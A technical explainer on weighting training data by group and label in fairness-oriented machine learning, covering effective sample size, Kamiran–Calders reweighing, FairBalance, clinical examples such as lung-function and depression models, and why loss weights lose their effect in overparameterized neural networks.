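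Weights can still matter for a flexible model if group membership isn't one of its inputs. In the loan example, changing the mix of groups then changes the repayment rate for the profile, and no function of income and payment history can equal both 70% and 50%. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, which would leave little use for weights. But they assume that people with the same features have the same outcome probabilities in the training and target populations, which isn't true of this model's features.

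Effective sample size puts a number on the added noise. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same sampling noise as the weighted data:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the 900/100 example, the equal group weights sum to 1,000, and their squares sum to 900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. If both groups have the same true average and the same spread, the weighted average of all 1,000 people is as noisy as a plain average of 360 people.

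For two groups with equal weight, the formula for effective size simplifies to 4 × n_A × n_B / n. With 100 minority members, the effective size stays below 400 however many majority members the developer adds. With 9,900 majority members, for example, it is 396.

The effective size of 360 describes the noise in estimating something the groups share, such as a common average, not how much we can learn from the data about the minority. Training on the minority alone would give an effective size of 100, so a model with equal group weight still uses a good deal of information from the majority.

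Collecting different data avoids this problem. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (*Representation Matters*, 2021) note that weighting can give an unbiased estimate of a target population's loss, but a very noisy one if a group is badly under-represented. They prove that, for a fixed model and a fixed total number of samples, the least noisy estimate of a chosen average of group losses uses weights inversely proportional to the spread of losses in each group. If the spread is the same in every group, every sample should have the same weight, and the developer should reach the desired balance by sampling more people from the small group. A sample of 500 from each group has an effective size of 1,000 instead of 360.

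### Two groups that differ by a constant

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, analyze a model in which the trade and the noise both have simple formulas. The outcome is a number y that depends on d features:

y = a_g + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + noise

The feature effects, β₁ to β_d, are the same in both groups, and only the intercept a_g differs. The features have the same distribution in both groups, so they carry no information about which group a person belongs to. The fitted model has one intercept for everyone.

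Suppose the true intercept is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. With plenty of data, weighted least squares estimates the feature effects correctly and gives an intercept of p, the minority's share of the weight. Predictions are then too low by 1 − p for the minority and too high by p for the majority. Apart from unpredictable noise, the squared error is (1 − p)² for the minority and p² for the majority.

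| Minority's share of weight | Minority excess error | Majority excess error | Average over the population (10% minority) | Average of the two groups | Effective sample size (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (per-sample) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 692 |
| 0.5 (equal group weight) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 360 |
| 1 (minority only) | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 100 |

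Equal group weight cuts the minority's excess error by more than two-thirds and multiplies the majority's by 25. The average excess error across the population rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because 90% of people are in the majority. The unweighted average of the two groups' excess errors falls from 0.41 to 0.25.

The first increases in weight lower the minority's error the most and raise the majority's the least. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minority's error by 0.17 and raises the majority's by 0.03. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the minority's error by 0.11 and raises the majority's by 0.09.

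Both groups have the same error at p = 0.5 because this model is symmetric. If the minority's outcomes were noisier, its total error would still be higher. If the model had a group indicator, it could fit both intercepts exactly, and lowering one group's error would no longer raise the other's.

### The best share for a limited sample

The table leaves out the error that comes from estimating the model on a finite sample. For large samples, Holstege and colleagues show that this adds approximately the following to each group's expected squared error:

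V = σ² × [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] × (d + 1)/n

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, p_tr is the minority's share of the training samples, and d + 1 is the number of estimated parameters, one for each feature plus the intercept. The quantity in square brackets equals n divided by the effective sample size n_eff, so V is σ²(d + 1)/n_eff. With noise variance 1, nine features and 1,000 samples, V is 0.010 under per-sample weighting and 0.028 under equal group weight.

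To find the best p, the developer must first decide how much each group's error matters. Let p_te be the minority's share in the population that the model should serve, or the share of importance that the developer wants to give it. Let δ be the difference between the two intercepts. The expected error, apart from the unavoidable noise, is:

[p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p²] δ² + V

The first term comes from using one intercept for two groups, and its slope with respect to p is 2δ²(p − p_te). The slope of V is 2σ²(d + 1)(p − p_tr) / [n p_tr(1 − p_tr)]. At the minimum the two slopes add up to zero. Dividing by 2δ² gives:

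(p − p_te) + η(p − p_tr) = 0, where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n δ² p_tr(1 − p_tr)]

Solving for p gives the best share:

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η)

p* lies between the target share and the share in the data, and η determines how close it is to the share in the data. A higher η means noise matters more relative to the difference between the groups.

With a target of 0.5, a training share of 0.1, noise variance 1 and nine features, the best shares are:

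| Difference between intercepts (δ) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Less than equal weight works better in small samples because the noise shrinks as the sample grows, while the error from sharing one intercept does not. That error, the first term, is lowest at p = 0.5. Its curve is flat there, so reducing p slightly barely raises it but lowers the noise right away.

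In the top row, the adjustment hardly matters. At n = 1,000, a share of 0.46 gives weights of 4.6 and 0.6 instead of 5 and 0.556, and the expected error falls from 0.278 to 0.276. The adjustment matters much more when the groups are nearly alike. With δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the expected error is 0.030 with equal group weight and 0.014 with per-sample weighting. The extra weight raises the minority's expected error from 0.018 to 0.030, because the added noise outweighs the better intercept. For this sample size and number of features, equal group weight helps the minority on new data only if the intercepts differ by more than about 0.18.

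The choice of p_te matters at least as much as the correction for noise. If the sample is representative and the developer wants to minimize the average error per person, p_te equals p_tr and the formula gives per-sample weighting at any sample size. A developer who cares only about the minority would set p_te to 1. With δ = 1 and n = 1,000, the best share is then 0.91, so even this developer should keep some weight on the majority, because the majority's data help to estimate the effects of the features.

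These formulas are approximations for large samples, and a developer rarely knows δ or σ² in advance. Holstege and colleagues therefore use held-out data to search for good weights.

### A shared equation for lung function

Lung medicine has a real example of a shared model with equal group weight. Clinicians judge a breathing test by comparing the result with the value predicted for a healthy person. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published prediction equations that gave different values for four ancestral groups. In 2023 it replaced them with a single set. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the new equations were built from the same people's data with the same statistical methods, but used only age, sex and height as predictors.

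*Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025) examined the result. The data covered 57,394 people of European ancestry, 8,255 Southeast Asian, 4,991 Northeast Asian and 3,545 African. GLI weighted each person by the inverse of their group's share, separately for each sex. Ignoring the split by sex, this reduces the effective sample size from about 74,000 to about 26,000, which is still large for a model with a few predictors.

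The European group had the largest predicted lung volumes, so a shared equation lowers the predictions for that group. For 19-year-olds of average height, the 2023 equations predict a forced vital capacity (the volume a person can blow out after a full breath) 300 mL lower for women and 450 mL lower for men than the 2012 European equations do, a difference of about 8% in both cases. Graham and colleagues compare the new equations with ones that include ancestry, so the difference reflects both the removal of ancestry as a predictor and the effect of the weights.

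They also found that equal total weights did not give the groups equal weight at every age, because the groups had different age distributions. Among adults, the European share of the weight rose steadily from age 25 to 95. The shared age curve was therefore fitted to data in which older adults were, by weight, more often European than younger adults. Graham and colleagues conclude that this made lung volume appear to decline too slowly with age. For women over 78 and men over 91, the 2023 prediction is higher than the 2012 prediction for any of the four groups.

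Martinez and colleagues' formula helps explain the drift, because a group's influence on a prediction depends on how common the person's features, including age, are in that group. But the formula always gives an average of the groups' own values, so it can't explain a prediction above all four. A likely reason for the overshoot is that the equations are restricted to one smooth age curve and one height effect for everyone.

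Balancing the groups within each age band would address the drift, but some bands have too few people. The Northeast Asian data included nobody under 10. The weight for Northeast Asian ancestry was 18.4 times the weight for European ancestry, and a spike in the Northeast Asian group's weight among men aged 90 to 95 came from a single person.

Graham and colleagues prefer an option that GLI already offered in 2012 for people of mixed or unknown ancestry. It averages the 2012 predictions for the four groups, so each group's prediction counts for a quarter at every age and height. The equations behind the average still use ancestry as a predictor, so developers need to know the ancestry of the people in the data, but clinicians don't need to know the ancestry of the person they are testing.

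## What balancing does when groups have different base rates

Equal group weight does not change the base rate within each group. In the earlier example, the rates stay at 50% for group A and 20% for the much smaller group B, while Kamiran–Calders reweighing moves both weighted rates to 47%. The two schemes therefore have very different effects on who gets a positive prediction.

### Average predictions under equal group weight

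Logistic regression multiplies each of a person's features by a coefficient, adds the results to an intercept, and treats the total as the log-odds of a positive label. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50% and −1.39 when p is 20%.

Suppose one of the features is a group indicator, which is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. At the minimum of the weighted cross-entropy, a small change in any coefficient no longer lowers the loss. For the intercept and the indicator, this means that within each group g:

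Σ_{i in g} w_i (f_i − y_i) = 0

Here f_i is the predicted probability for person i and y_i is the label, 1 or 0. Yu and colleagues base their analysis of FairBalance on this equation, which also determines the effect of weighting groups equally. Every member of a group has the same weight, so the weight cancels. The average prediction in each group must therefore equal its base rate, 50% for A and 20% for B, whether B's members have a weight of 1, 5 or 500.

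Balancing therefore leaves the 30-point gap in average predicted risk unchanged, though it can change individual predictions. If income matters more in B than in A, extra weight on B moves the shared income coefficient toward B's value, which raises some predictions in each group and lowers others. The equality is exact only on the training data, and a penalty on large coefficients makes it approximate even there.

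Without the indicator, the equation holds only for the two groups combined, so the weighted average prediction equals the weighted base rate. As in the earlier loan example, extra weight on the minority moves the shared prediction toward the minority's base rate. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, equal group weight lowers each group's average prediction from 47% to 35%.

The predictions for B are now closer to its base rate on average, but they are also lower. If a positive label means a patient has a disease, the model will tend to miss more of B's cases. In this setting, extra weight raises a minority's predictions only when the minority has the higher base rate.

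### How Kamiran–Calders reweighing shifts the log-odds

Suppose 10% of the people in group B with a certain set of features are positive, so the odds are 1 to 9. Kamiran–Calders reweighing gives B's positives a weight of 2.35 and its negatives 0.6625, which multiplies the odds by 2.35 / 0.6625, or 3.55. The positive rate for these people rises to 28% in the weighted data, and a model that fits that data well will predict 28%.

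The same multiplication applies to everyone in the group. On the log-odds scale it is a constant shift, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, write as:

logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1|G=g)

The first term is the log-odds of the overall base rate, and the second is the log-odds of the group's base rate. Predictions move down for groups with above-average base rates and up for groups with below-average ones. The formula holds in large samples for a correctly specified, unpenalized logistic regression that includes the group indicator.

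In the example, the shift is −0.12 for A and +1.27 for B. A member of A with a 50% chance of a positive label and a member of B with a 20% chance both get a prediction of 47%.

B moves much further because the overall rate is an average over people, and nine-tenths of them are in A. The overall rate is 3 points from A's base rate and 27 points from B's. With two groups, these distances are always inversely proportional to the groups' sizes.

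The shift depends only on the ratio between the weights of positives and negatives within a group, not on B's total weight. Under equal group weight that ratio is 1, so the shift is zero. Balancing the groups within each label keeps the Kamiran–Calders ratio, so it produces the same shift as their method.

### A simulation with known base rates

Ionescu and colleagues tested Kamiran–Calders reweighing on simulated data, where they knew every label was correct. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of each dataset. Its base rate was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's was always about 10%. The two sizes and three rates gave six conditions, and the team repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

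The label depended on group membership and three features unrelated to it. The team trained six classifiers with and without reweighing: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They counted a predicted probability of at least 50% as a positive prediction.

Reweighing raised the false negative rate of unpenalized logistic regression from 30.7% to 36.8% for a minority with the higher base rate, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 group members. The table gives this classifier's results by group size. The shifts follow from the formula above.

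| Group | Base rate (other group's) | Shift in log-odds | Change in false negative rate (points) | Change in missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, higher rate | 13.5% (10%) | −0.26 | +6.1 | +82 |
| Half the data, higher rate | 13.5% (10%) | −0.16 | +3.6 | +48 |
| Half the data, higher rate | 10% (7%) | −0.18 | +5.3 | +53 |
| Majority, higher rate | 10% (7%) | −0.07 | +2.0 | +20 |
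| Minority, lower rate | 7% (10%) | +0.32 | −11.2 | −78 |

The last row is the case most people have in mind when they recommend reweighing. A minority with the lower base rate gained a great deal, while the majority lost 2 points. When the groups had equal base rates, false negative rates changed by 0.1 points or less.

The damage depends on both the size of the shift and how many of a group's true cases are close to the 50% cutoff. The two half-sized groups had similar shifts, but the one with the 10% base rate lost more because more of its true cases were close to the cutoff.

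By the usual fairness measure, reweighing appeared to work whether the minority or the majority had the higher base rate. When the minority had the higher base rate, the gap in false negative rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that improvement came from the minority's false negative rate rising and the rest from the majority's falling. The corresponding share was 42% for groups of equal size and 15% when the majority had the higher base rate.

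Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition because the changes in the two groups' errors nearly cancel. By these figures, a population of 10,000 with 2,000 minority members would have about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. A developer who checked only overall accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that reweighing had improved fairness without reducing accuracy.

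The effect had the same direction for the other classifiers but varied in size. The higher-rate minority's false negative rate rose by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (penalized logistic regression). The decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before reweighing, and reweighing created a 4.3-point gap against the minority.

Reweighing only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 points to 2.1 when group A had the higher base rate. The remaining gap may seem surprising because the weights make group and label independent. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2020) argues that a near-optimal classifier trained on such data should come close to demographic parity.

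The simulation's settings explain the shortfall. Two people with identical features but different groups differed by 0.7 in their log-odds of a positive label. The groups' overall rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by only 0.34 in log-odds, because most people had features that made a positive label very likely or very unlikely whatever their group. Reweighing removes the 0.34, which is about half of the 0.7. Making group and label independent in the weighted data does not guarantee that the groups receive positive predictions at equal rates in the unweighted data.

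These results come from favorable conditions for prediction. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.96, far above what many real applications achieve, and it could use group membership directly. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effects may differ if a developer removes the group indicator and other features act as proxies for it. They also used only one cutoff.

They did not test equal group weight. In theory, it would have left their logistic regression's predictions unchanged apart from extra noise, because the model had the right form and included a group indicator. The 6-point loss for the higher-rate minority and the 11-point gain for the lower-rate minority would not have occurred.

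### Equal label mixes and equalized odds

Yu and colleagues give a different reason for changing the label mix. They claim a normally trained model cannot achieve equalized odds unless every group has the same weighted ratio of positives to negatives.

The argument starts from the fitting equation. Let T be a group's average prediction among its true positives and F its average prediction among its true negatives. Let W₁ and W₀ be the total weights of the group's positives and negatives. The equation then becomes W₁(1 − T) = W₀F, or:

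W₁ / W₀ = F / (1 − T)

If T and F are the same in every group, the right-hand side is the same too, so the weighted ratio of positives to negatives must be too. Per-sample weighting and equal group weight both leave that ratio at 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If the average prediction for true positives is 0.8 in both groups, the average for true negatives must be 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B.

Kamiran–Calders reweighing, FairBalance and joint balancing all satisfy this condition, which is necessary for equalized odds but doesn't guarantee it. FairBalance also sets the ratio to exactly 1, which forces T + F = 1 in every group. This guarantees a zero "average odds difference", which compares groups by the sum of their true and false positive rates. But the model can still be much better for one group than another, for example if the first has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 and the second has T = 0.7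 and F = 0.3.

The proof does not cover the whole claim. T and F are averages of predicted probabilities, so the result does not directly cover yes-or-no decisions made at a cutoff. It also excludes a perfect model, for which T is 1, F is 0, and the equation holds under any weights. Yu and colleagues assume that the labels have the same distribution in training and test data. They also assume that each group's data are independent of the others', which lets them apply the fitting equation to each group separately. In a logistic regression, a separate indicator for every group would also allow this.

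They tested the schemes on eight datasets with logistic regression, using 30 random splits into training and test data. The table gives median test results for four of the datasets, with groups defined by one or two attributes such as sex and race. The true positive rate gap is the largest difference in that rate between any two groups at a cutoff of 50%. The average odds difference uses predicted probabilities, as in the proof.

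| Dataset | Measure | No weights | Kamiran–Calders | FairBalance | FairBalanceVariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| | Average odds difference | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
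| | Average odds difference | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Bank marketing | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Average odds difference | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Credit card default | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | Average odds difference | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

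FairBalance was in the top rank for average odds difference on all eight datasets. Yu and colleagues recommend it for that reason and describe the loss of utility as small, relying mainly on AUC. AUC hardly changed, but accuracy fell by 6 points on the bank data and by 12 on the credit card data.

On the credit card data, the gap in actual decisions also widened from 0.04 to 0.17, even though the measure in the proof improved. A likely reason is that FairBalance trains the model as if half of each group were positive. In a group with a 10% base rate, for example, this multiplies the odds by nine, so a person with a 10% risk gets a prediction of 50%. Many people can cross the cutoff without any real change in how the model ranks them. A different cutoff might recover much of the lost accuracy, but the published comparison used 50%.

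The last two columns also offer a rare test of the effect of equal total group weights alone. FairBalance and FairBalanceVariant use the same label mix, but only the variant meets the instance balance condition. Their results are close on all four datasets, and neither consistently has the smaller true positive rate gap. Once the label mix was balanced, giving the groups equal total weight made little difference to these models.

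### When a group's cases go unrecorded

So far we have assumed that the base rates in the data are correct, but real labels often record what an institution noticed or decided. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of hiring data, where the label may be a biased hiring decision rather than a measure of whether the person would have been a good employee. They treat group membership as reliable and the label as possibly wrong.

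Suppose a disease affects 15% of people in both the majority and the minority, and the minority is a tenth of the population. Doctors diagnose every case in the majority but only half of those in the minority, so the recorded rates are 15% and 7.5%. Kamiran–Calders reweighing raises the minority's weighted rate to the overall recorded rate of 14.25%, which is close to the true 15%.

Now suppose the doctors missed nobody, and the minority's true rate is 7.5%. The recorded rates and the weights are the same as before, but reweighing now makes the model overestimate the minority's risk. A developer can't tell the two situations apart from the recorded rates alone, and needs outside evidence about how common the disease is in each group.

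In the first situation, equal group weight corrects neither the labels nor the predictions. If the model has a group indicator, its average prediction for the minority stays at the recorded 7.5%. Reweighing does better, but it can only give more weight to the cases that doctors recorded. If the missed patients are mostly people who rarely see a doctor, the model still has no examples of what their records look like when they are ill.

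Error rates are unreliable here as well. A false negative rate calculated from diagnoses leaves out everyone whom the doctors missed.

### Postpartum depression

In studies of postpartum depression, the choice of label reverses which group appears to be at higher risk. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used insurance records for 573,634 women in Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes, with clinically recognized depression as the label. After adjustment for other risk factors, White women's odds of having this label were 2.06 times those of Black women.

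A logistic regression trained on these records had a disparate impact of 0.31, meaning that it gave Black women positive predictions at 31% of the rate for White women. Kamiran–Calders reweighing raised the disparate impact to 0.79 and changed the difference in true positive rates from −0.19 to 0.02. Removing race from the model helped less, with figures of 0.61 and −0.05.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used a label that depends less on access to care. Their hospital in Los Angeles routinely gives every patient a depression questionnaire after a live birth, and the models predicted who would score above the clinical cutoff. Among 19,430 patients, the odds of screening positive were 1.38 to 1.47 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic White patients, depending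 on the questionnaire.

Before reweighing, the models gave minority patients positive predictions 23.8 percentage points more often than White patients, and minority patients had a false negative rate 18.4 points lower. Reweighing cut the gap in positive predictions to 2.2 points and left minority patients with a false negative rate 1.8 points higher. White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so the formula gave extra weight to the White patients who did. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing may therefore perpetuate bias against everyone else. The simulation study, which four members of that team later worked on, reproduces this pattern.

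The same formula favored Black women in the Medicaid data and disadvantaged minority patients in Los Angeles, yet the measured gap narrowed both times. The populations differ, so the choice of label may not explain the whole reversal. But there is good reason to think that diagnoses undercount depression in minority women. Earlier research cited by Wong and colleagues found that Black and Latina women were less likely than White women to start mental health care after a birth. Questionnaires also have errors. Some studies found that low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

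In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) prepared a depression model for use at an academic medical center. In 2019, the recorded rate of depression there was less than half as high for non-White patients as for White patients. They suspected that the records reflected who got treatment rather than who was ill, so in addition to ordinary Kamiran–Calders weights, they calculated weights that set the rate in both groups to one in seven, a figure from the medical literature.

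Neither version worked well. On the 2019 data, sensitivity (the true positive rate across all patients) fell from 0.95 to 0.66 with ordinary weights and to 0.71 with the literature rate. The weights alone probably don't explain such a large drop, because Kamiran–Calders reweighing doesn't change the overall share of positives. Disparate impact rose from 0.40 to 0.49 with ordinary weights and to 0.50 with the literature rate.

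Removing race and retraining without weights also gave 0.49, with a sensitivity of 0.94, and Liu and colleagues chose that model. It still flagged non-White patients about half as often as White patients. They acknowledge that the model's predictions could perpetuate underdiagnosis if that is what causes the difference in recorded rates.

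## Why weights can lose their effect in neural networks

Most of the models discussed so far could not fit every training example, so lowering one group's loss could mean raising another's. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves neither group with any training errors, whatever the weights. The weights then matter only if they affect which of the many perfect fits training finds. In many networks, they have this effect early in training, but it gradually fades.

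### A cutoff between two borrowers

Suppose a lender's training data contain just two customers. A majority customer with a credit score of 40 defaulted, and a minority customer with a score of 60 repaid. The model is a logistic regression with a slope a and an intercept b, which gives these log-odds of repayment:

a × (score − 50) / 10 + b

The cutoff is the score at which the log-odds are zero, and the model predicts repayment for anyone above it. Any cutoff between 40 and 60 classifies both customers correctly. With equal weights, training puts the cutoff at 50, halfway between the two customers' scores.

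The minority customer now gets nine times the weight, as in the 900/100 example. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, starting with both parameters at zero.

| Training steps | Probability given to the majority customer's default | Probability given to the minority customer's repayment | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 94% | 44.4 |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 47.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 99.94% | 48.3 |
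| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.9994% | 49.0 |

The extra weight at first pushes the cutoff well away from the minority customer, but then the cutoff drifts back toward 50.

The drift happens because the loss has no minimum. Multiplying both parameters by the same number greater than 1 leaves the cutoff where it is and makes both predictions more confident. Once both predictions are correct, more confidence always lowers the cross-entropy, so the parameters keep growing.

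Let m be a customer's margin, meaning the log-odds that the model gives to that customer's true outcome. When m is large, the cross-entropy is close to e^(−m), and a weight of 9 changes it to:

9e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 2.2))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, from the minority customer's margin. Training compensates by making that margin about 2.2 larger than the majority customer's. After 100 steps the margins are only 2.8 and 0.8, so the difference between them moves the cutoff a long way. As training continues, both margins keep growing but the difference stays near 2.2, so its effect on the cutoff shrinks toward zero.

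With more customers and more features, a linear model trained this way approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples are, not on their weights or how many copies of them the data contain. But removing examples can move it. If the lender discarded the majority customer and the next defaulter had a score of 30, the cutoff would approach 45 during training.

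Weights keep their effect when the model can't classify everyone correctly. Suppose a third customer had a score of 70 and defaulted, so that no single cutoff classifies all three correctly. The loss then has a minimum at finite parameter values, and the weights affect where that minimum is, however long training lasts.

### From linear models to real networks

Byrd and Lipton were the first to show clearly that something similar happens in practical neural networks, though they weighted classes rather than demographic groups. In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photos of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other.

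Early in training, networks with more weight on dogs labeled more test images as dogs. By the end, the share of images labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights, and test accuracy was between 80% and 85% across the range of weights.

The networks also tended to agree on which images showed dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses a majority vote of nine networks at each weight, which reduces random variation, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much the differently weighted models agree.

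When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network could still fit all of them, and the weights still made little difference. The weights' effect also faded in BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. But with the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers typically fine-tune it for only three or four.

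Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory. They considered a linear model and data that it can separate perfectly. After t training steps, the distance between the model's direction (its parameters rescaled to length 1) and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times:

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t)

Here γ is the largest achievable margin and M is a bound on the size of the weights. D measures how far the weights are from a particular set that emphasizes the examples nearest the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change how fast the model approaches the maximum-margin direction but not the direction itself. The approach is slow whatever the weights, because halving this bound requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

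When a linear model can't fully separate the data, Xu and colleagues divide the problem into an inseparable part, where the loss weights permanently affect the fit, and a separable part, where they lose their effect on the direction. For neural networks, they prove that as a penalty on parameter size shrinks to zero, the best-fitting network reaches the largest possible margin regardless of the loss weights. The proof assumes that the network has no bias terms (its version of intercepts), so it doesn't cover many networks in use.

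*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with class weights of up to 128:1. By about epoch 230, the networks labeled half of the test images as dogs, which was the true share, whatever their class weights. Vo also removed photos to make one class up to 16 times as large as the other, and weighted the loss to compensate. The networks still favored the larger class, as in Byrd and Lipton's version of the test.

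Vo ran each setting only three times. Another experiment was closer to group weighting because it treated cats and dogs as unequal subgroups of a single class of animals. But accuracy on new images was about 50%, no better than guessing between the two classes, so we can conclude little from the experiment.

### Ways to keep the effect

The most direct remedy is to stop training early. In the two-borrower example, a developer who stopped after 100 steps would keep a cutoff of 44.4. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) emphasizes that the tendency toward the maximum-margin solution appears very late in training, and that even linear models approach that solution exponentially slowly. Weights can therefore be useful for as long as most developers train, even if they would eventually lose their effect.

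A penalty on large parameter values also helps preserve the weights' effect, because it keeps the parameters from growing without limit. The usual version, L2 regularization, adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. With this penalty, Byrd and Lipton's class weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect, probably because it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. Vo found the same difference between L2 and dropout when the classes were equal in size. L2 did not help when the classes were unequal, which is when a developer would want the weights.

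Both remedies make the effect of a weight depend on how long training runs or how strong the penalty is. For example, a weight of 9 has a different effect after 100 steps than after 10,000. Byrd and Lipton point out that developers have no principled way to choose a stopping time or penalty that gives the weights their intended effect.

Model size can change the best weight even when the data are not separable. *Thumb on the Scale* derives the class weight that minimizes the error of the worse-off class in last-layer retraining with squared loss. It equals the usual ratio of class sizes plus an offset that depends on the smaller class's share and the number of model parameters per sample. On simulated data, this weight did much better than the usual ratio.

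Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed changing the margins directly. Their vector-scaling loss for a sample with margin m is:

ω × ln(1 + e^ι × e^(−Δm))

The first number, ω, is an ordinary sample weight, while ι shifts the margin and Δ rescales it. For linear models on separable data, ω and ι provably lose their effect in the long run, but Δ does not. If the minority customer in the example has a Δ of 1/2, that customer needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. The cutoff then settles at 46.7, twice as far from the minority customer as from the majority customer.

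At the start of training, however, the rescaling has the opposite of its intended effect. When all parameters are zero, a Δ of 1/2 has the same effect on the gradient as a sample weight of 1/2, so the minority customer initially counts for less. Kini and colleagues include the shift ι to offset this.

They tested a version for groups on Waterbirds, a benchmark where a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can score well on average by looking at the background. The benchmark has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

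Kini and colleagues gave smaller groups a smaller Δ, which works out to 0.29 for waterbirds on land and 1 for the largest group. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. Group distributionally robust optimization, which puts more weight on groups with high loss, reached 75.2%, and combining it with rescaled margins reached 79.9%. The comparison left out ordinary sample weights, so it doesn't show how much the new loss would improve on them.

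### Larger networks can memorize a small group

Discarding majority samples has a lasting effect because it changes which examples the model has to fit. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with joint-balancing weights for combinations of label and attribute in networks of different sizes.

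One dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the groups combine hair color with gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Trained with weights, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. In networks large enough to fit every training image, this error rose above 60%, even though average error fell. Sagawa and colleagues then cut every group to the size of the smallest group, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, close to the smallest weighted network's average of 11.3%.

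On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error with weights was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Among models that did fit all of it, the lowest was 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of training examples a model has to memorize. They simulated 3,000 samples in which an attribute matched the label 90% of the time. Some features predicted the attribute almost perfectly, but the features that predicted the label were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would be wrong about 16% of the time.

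A model that relies on the attribute has to memorize the 300 samples whose attribute doesn't match the label, while one that relies on the label's own features has to memorize about 480. Memorizing samples takes larger parameters, and the maximum-margin solution fits every sample with the smallest parameters. Training therefore tends to produce a model that relies on the attribute, and this model fails on new members of the minority groups even though it classified those in the training set perfectly.

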